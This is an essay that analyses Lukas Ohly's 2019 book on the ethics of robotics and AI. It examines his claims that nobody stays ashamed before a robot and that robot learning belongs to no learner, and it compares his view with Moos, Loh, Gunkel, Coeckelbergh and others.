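# Lukas Ohly's "Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz" (2019): structure and claims

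## The book, its author and its method

*Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Ethics of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence", 2019) is a short German monograph by the Protestant theologian Lukas Ohly on the moral standing of robots and AI systems. Ohly argues that meeting a robot lacks essential features of meeting another person. He says that nobody stays ashamed in front of a robot, and that when a robot learns, there is no being to whom the learning belongs.

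The academic press Peter Lang published the book in Berlin as volume 22 of the series "Theologisch-philosophische Beiträge zu Gegenwartsfragen" (theological and philosophical contributions to questions of the present). It has 165 pages, the last nine of them bibliography. Ohly has been managing editor of the series since 2016 and was a co-editor for some years before that, so the book's inclusion is little evidence of what other scholars thought of its argument. Librarians catalogued the book under robotics, artificial intelligence and theological ethics, but the heading closest to its main concern is "subject", in the philosophical sense of the one who experiences and acts.

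Little of the text of *Ethik der Robotik und der Künstlichen Intelligenz* is openly available. Without the book, most of the information about its claims comes from the publisher's description, two short paragraphs on the bookselling site READO. Neither the description nor the library record lists the chapters, so the order in which Ohly makes his argument cannot be determined from them.

Ohly has been a pastor of the Protestant Church of Kurhessen-Waldeck since 2000 and an adjunct professor at Goethe University Frankfurt since 2013. He took a degree in philosophy before his doctorate in systematic theology, the branch of theology that studies what Christian claims mean and whether they are coherent. His early books are about the beginning and end of human life. His dissertation, *Sterbehilfe* (2002), deals with assisted dying and human dignity. His second thesis, which German universities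 traditionally expect of future professors, appeared in 2008 and discusses objections in principle to germline therapy and reproductive cloning. Its subtitle already uses phenomenological vocabulary, referring to the *Leib*, the body as a person experiences it from the inside, and to becoming a self. *Theologie als Wissenschaft* (Theology as a Science, 2017) takes an expressly phenomenological approach to the foundations of theology.

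Ohly taught about machines before he wrote books about them. He gave a seminar on ethics in cyberspace in 2013 and one called "Mit Robotern zusammenleben – von Robotern gesteuert werden" (living with robots, being steered by robots) in the summer of 2014. In 2017 he and Catharina Wellhöfer-Schlüter published an article on privately owned drones. In the summer of 2019, the year the book came out, he lectured on the ethical problems of AI and robotics and held a seminar on persons, animals and computers, about "the moral status of intelligent beings". He repeated that seminar in Cologne and then in Frankfurt over the next two years.

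### What the book is for

According to the publisher's description, as reproduced by READO, public discussion of digitalisation swings between fantasies of salvation and visions of catastrophe, while theological ethics is still approaching the subject tentatively. Ohly responds with an *ethische Grundlegung*, an ethical groundwork, for the problems that intelligent and autonomous machines raise in applied ethics. A year earlier, he had published a survey of thirteen modern attempts to lay a foundation for theological ethics, from Karl Barth to Eilert Herms.

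Ohly's question about moral status belongs to the groundwork of ethics because applied questions presuppose an answer to it. Whether a robot should wash the residents of a care home, for example, is an applied question, and the answer depends on dignity, safety, staffing and what the residents want. These considerations all concern human beings, so they assume that only the human beings in the room count. If the robot itself had a claim to consideration, working it around the clock would need a justification too. An answer to Ohly's question might calm hopes for a machine saviour and fears of a machine usurper, which may depend on whether the machine is someone, but it would not calm other parts of the excitement he complains about, such as fears about jobs or surveillance.

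### The basic concepts

Theological ethics is the study of right action that draws on a religious understanding of human beings and God. Ohly works in its German Protestant tradition. His first subject was assisted dying. On that subject, a theological ethicist will ask whether the patient consents and who suffers, as a secular ethicist may, and may also ask what follows if a human life is a gift from God.

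Moral status is the standing of a being that others must take into account for its own sake. A dog has moral status if kicking it wrongs the dog as well as its owner, whereas kicking a bicycle wrongs only the owner. Ohly may not adopt this standard definition unchanged, because in 2014 he published an article called "Um seiner selbst willen" (for its own sake) which, according to its subtitle, criticises the use of that phrase to justify ethical claims.

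Robot ethicists usually ask separately whether a machine is a moral agent and whether it is a moral patient, a distinction the philosopher Janina Loh sets out in *Roboterethik*, an overview of the field. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. A moral patient is a being to which others owe moral duties, whether or not it has duties itself. A newborn is only a patient, because everyone owes it care but nobody blames it for crying. An adult who drives through a red light is both agent and patient. Loh adds that every agent has moral value, though some beings with moral value are not agents, and that people ordinarily attribute full agency only to humans.

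Loh's broad idea of moral value includes landscapes, ecosystems, houses, cars and smartphones, even where their value may be purely instrumental. In that sense a robot obviously has a place in ethics, and no theologian needs to deny it. Ohly asks a harder question about the robot's own moral standing. His claims can be roughly sorted, though he doesn't sort them this way himself, into a point about shame, which bears on whether a robot could be a moral patient, and a point about learning, which bears on whether it could be a moral agent.

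Phenomenology is a philosophical method that describes how things show themselves in experience before explaining what causes them. For example, a person lying awake at night who hears footsteps on the stairs hears somebody coming up. She does not first hear a series of thuds and then infer that a person is probably causing them. A physicist can explain the sound waves, but that explanation comes later and answers a different question. Ohly names several phenomenologists as a focus of his research, including Edmund Husserl, who founded the movement, and Martin Heidegger.

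The experience that matters most for the book is the intersubjective encounter, in which a person meets someone who has a point of view of their own. For example, two strangers reach for the same door handle and both step back, because each has noticed that the other has noticed. People have no such encounter with a door that opens by itself.

### Starting from the encounter

The more familiar way to determine a machine's status is to list capacities. For moral agency, Loh reports, the candidates include freedom, thinking, understanding, consciousness, perception, communication, empathy and emotion. One decides which capacities matter, checks whether the machine has them, and assigns its status accordingly. The second step is the problem, because nobody can find understanding by opening up a robot.

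Loh describes how Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen avoid this problem in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. They require only functional equivalence, meaning that the machine has to work as if it understood, whether or not it really does. Moral agency then comes in degrees, depending on how autonomous and how sensitive to values a system is. Kismet, a robot head that moves its ears, eyes and lips and reacts to a human voice, is at the bottom of their scale. Wallach and Allen call it an "operational" moral agent because it remains wholly under the control of its designers and users. "Functional" agents rank higher. One example is MedEthEx, an expert system for medical ethics that can assess a moral problem and respond to it. Catrin Misselhorn, another philosopher in Loh's overview, asks whether a system initiates its own behaviour and acts for reasons. On this sort of view, it is secondary whether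 the reasons came from upbringing or from programming.

According to the publisher's description, essential phenomena of intersubjective encounters do not occur with robots. This suggests the following method. Ohly would first describe what happens when one person meets another and identify the features without which it would no longer be a meeting with a person. He would then look for those features in dealings with robots. If they were absent, and for more than accidental reasons, he would conclude that robots lack the standing that persons have. The publisher states that the features are absent and that robots lack this standing, but the rest of the method is inference.

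Wallach and Allen also start from appearances, but they take the position of an observer who compares two pieces of behaviour, whereas a phenomenologist takes the position of someone involved. One of their examples is a driverless train whose program stops it whenever people are on the track. From the outside, its situation resembles one in which a human driver would have to make a moral decision, and for them that is enough to make it worth thinking about the train as a moral agent. Kismet could do very well in such a comparison and still leave the person in front of it feeling alone in the room.

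This starting point has an advantage over a list of capacities, which engineers can treat as a specification. Anyone who denied robots moral status in 2019 because they could not hold a conversation would have had to change their mind within a few years. Ohly's criteria, according to the description, "cannot be rebuilt". If he is right, improving a robot would not bring it closer to meeting them, and he does not need to find out what is going on inside the machine.

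This approach has a drawback, however, because people can be wrong about whether they are encountering someone. What sounds like footsteps on the stairs may turn out to be a heating pipe. A caller may also mistake a tired man's voice on a helpline for a recording and hang up. She has not experienced meeting anyone, but his moral status is unchanged. So what appears in a particular encounter cannot settle who has moral status. Ohly needs a stronger claim about what can and cannot appear, and the description does say that one *cannot* be lastingly ashamed before a robot. The word "lastingly" lets him set aside reactions that fade once people think about what they are facing.

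To get from a description of experience to a claim that something cannot be so, Husserl varied an example in imagination until it stopped being an example of its kind. This showed what was essential to it. Perhaps Ohly does something similar. The German word in the description, *wesentlich*, can mean "essential" in Husserl's strict sense, but in everyday German it often means only "important", so it is weak evidence that he does.

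A critic will also say that how robots strike people is a fact about people, not about robots. Phenomenologists usually reply that people have never had any other way to recognise a person. People meet their neighbour as someone first and form theories of consciousness afterwards, so the capacity theorist also starts from encounters. This reply seems correct, and it explains why the idea of a person comes from encounters. But it does not yet show that whatever fails to appear as a person is not one, and the helpline case suggests that this second claim needs its own argument.

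The description calls lasting shame and attributable learning "theological criteria" of human status, which is puzzling because neither seems to need a premise about God. An atheist, for example, can check whether she stays ashamed before a robot. The title of Ohly's 2015 book on the Holy Spirit, *Anwesenheit und Anerkennung* (Presence and Recognition), suggests that he already treated the presence of others and people's recognition of each other as theological subjects. The criteria may therefore be theological because people receive the presence of another person and cannot produce it. "Cannot be rebuilt" would then be a remark about creation as much as about engineering. This is a conjecture from titles, and the argument in the book may be different.

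Other theologians have applied the same method to robots and classified them differently. Philipp Stoellger's *Roboter als Ding und Un-Ding* (the robot as thing and un-thing, 2022) starts from phenomenology and hermeneutics (the theory of understanding and interpretation), and expressly not from empirical research. Its subtitle places robots among the "in-between beings", somewhere between human and machine. Ohly draws a much sharper line between the two, at least in the publisher's summary. Starting from phenomenology evidently does not by itself settle how to classify robots, and much must depend on which experiences one chooses to describe.

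### Reception

Reviews devoted to the 2019 book alone are hard to find. The clearest mention of it in later scholarship is in a review essay by Max Tretter (2026), *Von selbstreplizierenden Sonden zu konkreten Anwendungskontexten* (from self-replicating probes to concrete contexts of application). Tretter, a theological ethicist in Erlangen, surveys monographs on AI by theologians from the German-speaking world, but covers only those that examine a particular field of use. He acknowledges that this excludes more foundational work, including Ohly's book, a later one by Ohly on ChatGPT, and books by Lukas Brand, Ahmad Milad Karimi and Yannick Schlote. He writes that these studies nevertheless supply the concepts and norms on which an analysis of concrete cases depends.

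Tretter's essay gives the book a place in the field without assessing its argument, but the rest of the essay shows how such a groundwork could be used. Tretter finds that theologians have concentrated on health care and weapons, and those he reviews repeatedly face the questions Ohly addresses. Alexandra Kaiser-Duliba, who writes on robots in nursing, needs an account of what a person is to say which machines fail to do justice to one, and she takes it from the French philosopher Paul Ricœur. Nicole Kunkel, who writes on weapons, argues that AI weapons systems should not be called "autonomous" because autonomy requires a capacity to take responsibility. Tretter thinks such studies could extend to other fields of use, particularly if they drew more on fundamental ethical reflection about AI.

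Ohly covers the foundational works in a companion survey, *Theologische Ethik und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a twelve-page article in the journal *Verkündigung und Forschung*.

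## Shame, personhood and what is owed to robots

Ohly's claim about shame takes up half a sentence in the description that READO reproduces: one cannot be lastingly (*anhaltend*) ashamed before robots. The adverb leaves room for brief shame. A man who steps out of the shower and finds a cleaning robot's camera pointed at him may well reach for a towel, but on Ohly's claim the feeling would pass when he thought about it. If a person had seen him, thinking about it would probably make the feeling worse.

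The best-known explanation of how shame could reveal another person comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* (1943). A man listens at a door and looks through the keyhole, out of jealousy or curiosity. While he is alone, he is absorbed in the scene inside and gives no thought to himself. Then he hears footsteps in the corridor and is immediately ashamed, because he sees himself as somebody else sees him, crouching at a keyhole. Sartre thinks he could not have got this view of himself on his own. To be ashamed is to admit that one is what the other person sees, so the eavesdropper has already accepted that another person exists, without making any inference about minds.

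For Emmanuel Levinas, another French phenomenologist, people are ashamed when they discover that their own freedom does injustice to someone (*Totality and Infinity*, 1961). A commuter who shoves past a woman on the stairs and then notices her crutches can feel this shame even if she never saw who pushed her. Sartre's eavesdropper, by contrast, is ashamed because someone has seen him.

Ohly had written about both Sartre and Levinas before the 2019 book. His curriculum vitae (Ohly, 2025) lists a 2006 article on them whose title links "the real Other" to the reality of God. In 2005 he taught a seminar on the Other and published an essay on meeting the dead that revises one of Sartre's views. The publisher's description of the 2019 book mentions neither Sartre nor the keyhole scene, so it doesn't show whether Ohly uses the scene there.

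### The argument in steps

The description contains the claim about shame and a conclusion about human status, with nothing in between. One way to reconstruct the argument is this:

1. If someone is a person, it is possible to be lastingly ashamed before them.
2. It is not possible to be lastingly ashamed before a robot.
3. Therefore no robot is a person.

Premise 1 has to be about possibility, because people meet their neighbours every day without shame. It also has to hold for every person, because if lasting shame were only a frequent part of meeting persons, a being that never caused it might still be a person.

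The conclusion does not settle whether robots have moral status, since a dog can have moral status without being a person. To show that people owe robots nothing, Ohly needs a further premise, for instance that a robot could only have the standing of a person or none at all. In *Soziale Roboter aus ethischer Sicht*, Bendel and Kreis tie moral rights to sentience, the ability to suffer or consciousness, and conclude that, as far as the robot itself is concerned, people may treat it however they like. Abusing a humanlike robot may make someone brutal, but the victims are then the abuser and the people he goes on to hurt. Ohly could agree with all of this, but he would then be relying on a list of capacities, which he meant to avoid by starting from encounters.

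Shame can also be related to status in two ways. It may be evidence of status, since people are sensitive to the presence of others, and the best explanation for why no robot ever sets off lasting shame is that nobody is there. Or status may consist in how the other shows itself in the encounter, with no further fact for shame to indicate. Schnell and Nehlsen describe a related contrast between two traditions of thinking about persons. In analytic philosophy, they write, a person is someone to whom others ascribe things. For Peter Strawson, these things are bodily characteristics and states of consciousness, and the person is a he, she or it whom people talk about. In the philosophy of dialogue, the basic notion is the encounter.

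Ohly's word "cannot" fits the second reading better, since evidence can always be misleading. But that reading also commits him to the stronger claim that status consists in showing oneself in a certain way, and it is then hard to see what protects a human being who does not show themselves that way.

### Testing the premises

A woman who finds a hidden camera in a changing room may be ashamed for months, but nobody concludes that the camera is a person. She is ashamed before whoever watches the recording. The same applies to many robots. Bendel and Kreis point out that social robots usually carry cameras and microphones, so they are potential spies in the home, and that employees may later review a conversation with a machine. So the man from the bathroom who still feels bad the next day is not a counterexample to premise 2 if he is bothered by the thought of somebody in an office looking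 at the footage.

The camera may also have been broken all along. Sartre considers a similar case, in which the eavesdropper turns round and finds the corridor empty. He may still give up eavesdropping, or he may carry on with his heart pounding, listening for every creak. Shame can therefore last even when nobody is there. This weakens shame as evidence of somebody's presence but doesn't make it useless, because shame could still occur every time somebody is there, even if it sometimes occurs when nobody is.

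Newborns suggest that this alarm does miss some people. Parents undress in front of a newborn without shame, and on Sartre's account they have no reason to feel any, since the baby forms no view of them. If Ohly means this kind of shame, either premise 1 is false or newborns are not persons, and he would hardly accept the latter. Levinas's kind of shame fits newborns better, since a father who has screamed at a crying baby can feel ashamed before that child for years.

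People can also feel shame before an unconscious patient. A surgeon who joked about an anaesthetised woman's body may be unable to look her in the eye at the follow-up, although she heard nothing. A nurse can be ashamed of having left a man in a coma uncovered, even if he never wakes up. Ohly's 2006 article on withdrawing life support from coma patients and the essay on meeting the dead make it unlikely that he limits encounters to people who can look back. He therefore probably needs something like Levinas's concept of shame, whatever he took from Sartre.

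If people can feel shame before beings that cannot judge anyone, it is difficult to exclude animals. A man who has hit his dog and sees it creep back to him may be ashamed for a long time. The philosopher Jacques Derrida wrote at length about his embarrassment at standing naked before his cat. If such shame can last, it does not distinguish a specifically human status. If it cannot, then a being can have moral status without it, as the dog does. Either way, people cannot infer what they owe robots from the fact that they feel no shame before them.

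In *Digitaler Animismus* (2021), the theologian Thorsten Moos gives a reason to believe premise 2. He argues that someone chatting with a machine either knows what it is and enjoys the thrill of pretending, or mistakes it for a real person, but only until she learns that she is talking to a bot. Shame that rested on this mistake would presumably end then too.

But her shame ends because she learns what the other party is, and nothing in the conversation has to change. If someone falsely told her that a human pen friend was a bot, her shame before him might vanish just as quickly. A phenomenologist can rightly reply that knowledge changes how things appear, as a figure in a shop window looks different once one sees that it is a mannequin. But people who already believe that robots are not persons will stop being ashamed before them on reflection, so their reaction can't be an independent reason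 for the belief. This seems to be the most serious problem with the argument, and it comes from the word "lastingly", which also protects the argument from easy counterexamples.

A patient washed by a care robot may be relieved that nobody sees him, in which case premise 2 describes an advantage of the machine. Or he may be ashamed in front of his children because they have left him to a robot. In an article published by the Katholische Akademie in Bayern (2026), Alexandra Kaiser-Duliba stresses that Ricœur's idea of the person includes the body, the feelings and above all the life story. By that standard, being washed by a robot might spare the patient embarrassment and still be bad treatment, for instance if washing was the only time of day when somebody asked about his life.

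Experiments support the idea that a machine can spare people embarrassment. In *Robots Do Not Judge*, Jana Holthöwer and Jenny van Doorn (2023) ran five studies in the laboratory, in the field and online, comparing robots with human staff in awkward situations, such as getting medicine for a sexually transmitted disease or having an employee point out one's mistake. People felt less judged by the robot and preferred it when they had to get the medicine, though a more humanlike robot made them feel more judged than a machinelike one. The studies measured feelings and choices during a service encounter, not lasting shame. To test premise 2, researchers would have to question participants again weeks later and, because of the hidden camera, also ask before whom they were still ashamed. Even if every answer favoured Ohly, it would show only that people do not stay ashamed before the robots of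 the day, which does not prove that they cannot.

### Whether human status can be built

Ohly's "cannot" depends on his further claim that his criteria cannot be rebuilt. That claim, which would be rash as a forecast about engineering, makes more sense if people can receive another person's presence but cannot produce it. On this view, an engineer could build everything that prompts shame, such as eyes that follow the user and a disappointed tone of voice, without building a person. Ohly returned to the limits of digital making in a 2023 essay, which draws on Hannah Arendt and, according to its subtitle, on the theology of creation.

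A good objection to this is that parents do not build their child's presence either, yet someone is there. Engineers who cannot manufacture a someone might likewise assemble a machine in which someone is unexpectedly present. Ohly could call this a gift rather than a product and keep his thesis that human status cannot be built, but he would have to give up the thesis that no robot can have it.

It is less obvious why shame should be a theological criterion. One answer comes from Genesis, where Adam and Eve discover that they are naked, cover themselves and hide from God among the trees. Even Sartre, an atheist, describes shame before God as shame before a subject who can never become an object. If people are ultimately ashamed before God, this would explain why shame can last when no one else is there. Ohly paired the real Other with the reality of God in a 2006 title, but only the title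 points toward this answer. The answer also has an unwelcome consequence. A person could be lastingly ashamed before God of how she had treated a robot, so the difference between robots and people would have to rest on something else.

Moos offers a criterion that depends more clearly on theology. In the Protestant doctrine of justification, human freedom regularly fails, and God accepts people regardless of ability or achievement. For Moos, recognising someone's dignity means seeing a human being, with all the damage to their freedom, as a child of God. Nobody wants a machine whose freedom regularly fails, and when a machine goes wrong, its makers repair it rather than entrust it to God's forgiveness. Moos says that people who dream of perfectly moral machines are imagining a freedom without grace, which he does not consider freedom. His account also covers newborns and coma patients, since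 God's acceptance does not depend on what they can do or how they appear.

He also uses shame, which he calls in a footnote a kind of moral Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by whether they can pass for human in conversation. He writes that the first time he is ashamed before an AI, he will have recognised it as an Other under whose gaze he lives. He sees no sign of this in the technology of his time. If it happened, he says, people would have to discuss the ethics of AI with the machines as well as among themselves, and Christians would tell the machines about Jesus Christ and baptise them. The only work by Ohly in his bibliography is the article on self-driving cars, so he does not seem to have taken the idea from the book.

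Moos's version of the criterion is better, because a machine's failure gives some information only if the machine could have passed. Ohly can explain away any report of lasting shame before a robot by saying that the person was really ashamed before its makers or herself, or had not thought hard enough. Each explanation will sometimes be right. But if one is always available, shame no longer decides anything, and his conclusion rests entirely on his belief about creation. A fair test would be whether someone who knows exactly what the machine is, and knows that no human will ever find out what she did to it, still feels a year later that she owes it an apology.

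Stoellger suggests a similar test for the soul, which is whether people would marry, baptise or bury a robot. Soldiers in Taji, Iraq, gave a military burial with a 21-gun salute to a bomb-disposal robot they had named Boomer. A funeral is evidently too weak a test, since soldiers can honour what a thing meant to them without believing that anyone has died. Stoellger thinks that robots can be "as-friends", which matter to people the way a father figure does, but that they cannot befriend anyone in return.

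### Coeckelbergh and Gunkel

The chapter *Social Robots and Society* traces disagreement about the moral status of robots to two considerations: whether robots can have, imitate or represent morally relevant properties, and how people relate to them. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel are the best-known philosophers who start from relations, so they are closer to Ohly's method than Bendel and Kreis are, but they reach a different conclusion from his.

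In *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), Coeckelbergh argues that a being's moral status grows out of how people live with it and talk about it, rather than being discovered first and then guiding their behaviour. These practices differ between cultures and periods, so in his view nobody can settle the status of robots in advance. Gunkel takes from Levinas the idea that another's claim on us comes before any knowledge of what the other is, so asking for proof of consciousness first gets the order wrong. In *The Machine Question* (2012), he treats the question about machines as the counterpart of the question about animals. This comparison is uncomfortable for Ohly because philosophers in Descartes's tradition once excluded animals as mere mechanisms.

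Both could also use Ohly's own example against him. The eavesdropper's shame can count as a sign of someone else only because he does not choose who shames him. A philosopher who decides beforehand that certain beings can never cause this shame is no longer open to such a sign from them.

Ohly's best reply is that not every relation is an encounter. People name their cars and thank their navigation systems, and if habits like these conferred status, it would be too easy to acquire. Lasting shame is harder to produce, since nobody can decide to feel it. He could add that a purely relational view fails to protect people who need it, because in a society that treats slaves as tools, the existing relations give them that status.

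Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can answer that they describe how societies grant status to make those societies suspicious of their exclusions, not to approve existing relations. That is fair, but to say that the slave society was wrong, they need a claim that holds even when everyone ignores it. Levinas supplies one, but the question remains whether a robot makes such a claim. If Ohly thinks that status consists in how others appear, he has the same difficulty, because slaveholders often felt no shame before their slaves. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel have the stronger position on robots that do not exist yet, since neither shame nor anything else in the description rules those robots out.

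### What machines do to people

Moos thinks ethics can make progress without settling any of this. He studies what he calls digital animism, the practices in which people treat machines as subjects, and asks which of them degrade the people involved. In his view, a practice degrades someone if it fundamentally contradicts their understanding of themselves as a free and self-determining subject. Good results are not enough to justify a practice, because no quality of care could make up for a degrading way of providing it. He also does not demand as much human control as possible, since nobody feels degraded when a car switches on its own headlights.

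Moos distinguishes two senses of "subject". In Kant's sense, everyone with dignity is a subject before any experience, and no practice can change that. In the other sense, people are subjects to the extent that a practice allows them to be. A doctor who explains an operation and asks for consent treats the patient as someone who decides. If the doctor instead holds out a form just before surgery and mentions that it is routine, the patient has very little say, although his dignity is the same. This distinction lets Moos examine a care robot without asking whether it is a person. He would ask whether the man it washes can do more for himself than before, or feels that it is ordering him about. The developers of BILLIE, an on-screen assistant that responds to emotions, made it reserved so that users would not become too attached, and Moos thinks such restraint may prevent lasting harm to their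 standing as subjects.

His criterion also covers people with severe dementia. He says their treatment is degrading when their carers experience it as degrading and feel degraded themselves, because there is only one human dignity and nobody can damage it in one person alone. But carers can become hardened and fail to notice the degradation. Elsewhere Moos appeals to the judgement of a typical uninvolved observer. This helps, but the observer then has to know what degradation looks like without asking the person concerned.

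Gunkel would object to Moos's rule that ethics must never regard a technical system as an end in itself. The word "never" is hard to reconcile with a shame test that a machine might one day pass. Moos can reply that the rule is provisional, and he does write that human beings remain morally among themselves for the time being. But an ethicist who followed the rule strictly would be the last to notice that this had changed.

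For now, Moos's approach catches harms that the argument from shame misses. He begins his lecture with a father who complained on his blog that Amazon's voice assistant was ruining his daughter's manners. She had learned that Alexa obeyed clear commands without "please" or "thank you", and had started to treat her family the same way. The father wanted a children's mode that would respond only to "Alexa, please". Nobody had wronged Alexa or needed to be ashamed before it, but the family had a problem.

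## Learning, action and responsibility

The sentence about shame in the READO description also claims that people cannot attribute a robot's capacity to learn to any being that learns. On this view, robots have a capacity to learn that belongs to no one. The German verb for "attribute" here is *zurechnen*, which lawyers and moral philosophers also use when they hold someone accountable for a deed. A paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, uses the related noun when discussing whether a self-driving car or military software can be accountable. The verb therefore suggests a link between learning and responsibility, although the description mentions neither responsibility nor action.

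### Getting better and having learned

Machine learning can be described without mentioning a learner, just as we can say that a new lock turns more smoothly after a few weeks of use without saying that it has learned anything. Machine learning is far more impressive than that, but the usual procedure is simple to describe. Felix Voigtlaender, who works on machine learning, explains it in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), edited by Holischka, Kreisbeck and colleagues. Engineers start with a randomly generated network that works badly. They feed it an example, compare the result with the one they want, and adjust the connections so that the network does slightly better. Then they repeat this with the next example.

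Voigtlaender also recalls Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof. Hans was in fact watching the questioner, who relaxed when the number was right. An image classifier that is supposed to tell wolves from huskies may similarly be relying on snow in the pictures. Both reach the right answers through the wrong skill. But Hans had learned to read people, and nobody doubts that there was a horse who had learned it. Ohly sees no such learner in a robot, so his complaint would stand even if better data corrected the robot's skill.

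Janina Loh is more willing to say that robots learn. In the technology-law journal InTeR (2018), she describes Cog, a robot that pushed a toy car around. After several attempts, Cog stopped pushing the car from the side, where it would not roll, and pushed only from the front or back, although nobody had programmed it to. Loh writes that Cog learns from experience. She also tentatively suggests a position she calls "mathenocentrism", from the Greek for learning, on which whatever can learn has value in itself. This is almost the reverse of Ohly's view. She sets the threshold at programs that can produce different outputs from the same input, which seems wrong, since a program that rolls dice would pass. Still, Cog was a single robot with its own history of failed pushes, so it is natural to say that it learned.

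### One cup and a thousand robots

The following illustration is not Ohly's. Engineers train a robot to pick up a cup. At first it knocks the cup over, but after several thousand attempts it grips reliably. The engineers then copy its software to a thousand other robots, all of which pick up a cup on the first try. Which being has learned to pick up a cup?

The first robot made all the attempts to pick up a cup. But if the engineers copy its memory to a thousand other robots and then wipe the original, the first robot can no longer pick up a cup, while the others can without ever having practised. The software is a poor candidate for the learner, because a file on a server has never gripped anything. Nor did all the robots learn, since the thousand have the ability without having learned it, like a man who wakes up speaking Portuguese. That leaves Ohly's answer that no being did the learning,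 which an engineer could accept without changing the technical report.

However, the copying gives little support to that answer. If surgeons could copy a pianist's skill into a thousand other people, she would still be the only one of them who had learned the piano, because what happens to a skill later cannot change who acquired it. So the first robot remains the best candidate for the one that learned. Whether it was anyone at all while it practised was already an open question before the copying.

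In *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?* (2024), Ohly himself discusses something close to the copying case. He points out that many people use the same language model at once and that it develops a different "virtual profile" with each of them. He concludes that the model differs from itself rather than from others, and so is not identical with itself. This does not follow, since one recipe can produce different cakes in different kitchens and still be one recipe. His observation does imply that the model is not an individual, though the profiles might be.

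Ohly's separate argument against the profiles is that they arise by adapting to a user, whereas a child is already an individual when she starts adapting to her surroundings. If she had no individuality to begin with, he argues, she would never become herself, because she would remain whatever her surroundings made of her. He concludes that personal individuality cannot be the effect of a causal process, which he calls a point of logic, not psychology.

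### Agents that keep notes

Many AI agents of 2026 store memories between tasks, usually as notes they read before starting the next one. Suppose an agent that does a bakery's accounts notes in March that the flour supplier sends every invoice twice, then checks for duplicates in April. Unlike the thousand robots, this agent has a history that no other agent shares. Ohly allowed for something similar in 2024, when he wrote that a text generator could develop an individual profile if one person used it regularly.

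It is unclear whether this agent has learned. The bakery can give its notes to a second agent, or keep the notes and replace the underlying model, and the successor will catch the duplicates just as well. When a new human bookkeeper reads a predecessor's notes, two people have clearly learned about the invoices, one from experience and one from reading. With the agent, the notes may join two stages in the life of one learner, or they may pass between systems in which nobody is learning. Reliance on notes doesn't prove that nobody is there, since a man with severe amnesia who gets through the day with a notebook is certainly someone. Tretter urges theological ethicists to keep up with AI agents. On learning, the new systems weaken Ohly's remark about many users sharing one model, but they don't affect his main claim.

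That claim now depends on the premise that individuality has no causal explanation. Every person has a causal history, so Ohly needs to say what that history leaves out. He follows the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who distinguished *who* somebody is from *what* somebody is. Any list of a person's qualities describes a type that others could also fit. Ohly adds that individuality is something that happens to a person and to those who meet her, rather than a further quality. A virtual profile, by contrast, can be described completely by its properties. But if individuality is not a property, a complete list of an agent's properties would omit it even if the agent had it, as a complete list of a baby's properties would, so the list cannot show that the agent lacks individuality.

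### Metzinger's objection

In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that there are no selves. On his account, the brain builds a model of the whole organism, and the organism takes itself to be a self because it does not recognise this model as a model. If he is right, a girl who learns to ride a bicycle has no self, and Ohly's criterion seems to exclude her along with the robot.

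Ohly replied to Metzinger in a 2011 journal article whose title refers to the "return of the homunculus", the little man in the head that bad theories of mind use to explain perception. The title suggests the following argument, which is a reconstruction: an illusion has to deceive somebody, so a philosopher who explains the self as an illusion has reintroduced the homunculus. Metzinger can answer that the organism as a whole is deceived and that no inner spectator is necessary.

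That answer seems sound, but it makes the objection to Ohly much weaker. An organism is a being, and the description of his book requires only a being (*Wesen*) that learns, not a self. When the girl on the bicycle falls off and grazes her knee, it hurts, even if she has no self in Metzinger's sense. To equate her with the robot, a critic would have to show either that she has no such experience or that the robot has it too. Metzinger does not deny that she has it, but he thinks machines could in principle have conscious experience and has called on researchers not to build any that might suffer. His view is therefore a stronger objection to Ohly's thesis that human status cannot be built than to the claim about learning.

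### From "no one learns" to "no one acts"

Even if Ohly is right that no one learns when a robot learns, it does not follow that no one acts. He would need a further premise, such as "only a being that can learn can act". That premise is false, because a woman whose brain injury stops her from forming new memories can still tell a lie or apologise for one.

A better premise is that learning and acting both require somebody who does them. "No one acts" then follows from the assumption that nobody is there, but the point about learning becomes an example of that assumption instead of a reason for it. Ohly would still have to show that nobody is there, which the argument from shame could not do.

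Axel Siegemund, who holds a chair in Aachen for questions on the border of theology, science and technology, argues that robots do not decide anything, and his argument does not rely on learning. He writes that a machine that prints a part to fit a mould has nothing to decide, whereas one that could use either screws or rivets faces a choice. In *„Ein Bild, das uns gleich sei“* (2021), he sets four conditions for a real decision. The future must be open, so that outsiders can lose control of the outcome. Whoever decides must give reasons that do not come entirely from outside, must be able to place the decision within the customs of a society, and must have a will. He thinks a will depends so little on intellect that engineers who wanted a robot to have one might do well to make it less intelligent.

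These conditions are more useful than Ohly's claim about learning because it is easier to say what would satisfy them. Siegemund accepts the consequence that robots able to communicate willingly and with reasons would no longer be robots, and that people would have to negotiate with them. AI agents already give reasons for most of what they do, so the main dispute about them is likely to be whether those reasons are their own.

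### From "no one acts" to "no one is responsible"

If a robot does not act, it is presumably not responsible for anything, but people may still be. A landlord, for example, is responsible for an icy staircase even though a staircase does not act. The conclusion that *no one* is responsible also requires the premise that no human being is responsible, which is plainly untrue in most accidents.

Loh describes a less clear case. A self-driving ambulance is carrying a badly injured girl to hospital when another girl runs into the road. Braking would kill the passenger, and driving on would kill the pedestrian. Either way, the ambulance follows some moral principle. If programmers ranked passengers above pedestrians, the decision is theirs. If the ranking emerged in training, perhaps nobody chose it, and then the question of who learned does bear on who is responsible.

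Ohly's article *Was heißt hier autonom?* ("What does 'autonomous' mean here?"), also published in 2019, deals with the moral authorship of self-driving cars, or whether people can morally attribute a decision to the car. Engineers call a car autonomous if it drives without human help, while Kant called a will autonomous if it gives itself its own law. The title and the library's keywords show that Ohly raises the question, but not how he answers it. An answer in keeping with his other work would be that the car causes the braking without being its author, much as a printer produces a letter. This too is a reconstruction. In 2024 he wrote that AI can "make decisions" but denied that it can act, so he evidently does not think that every decision has an author in the moral sense.

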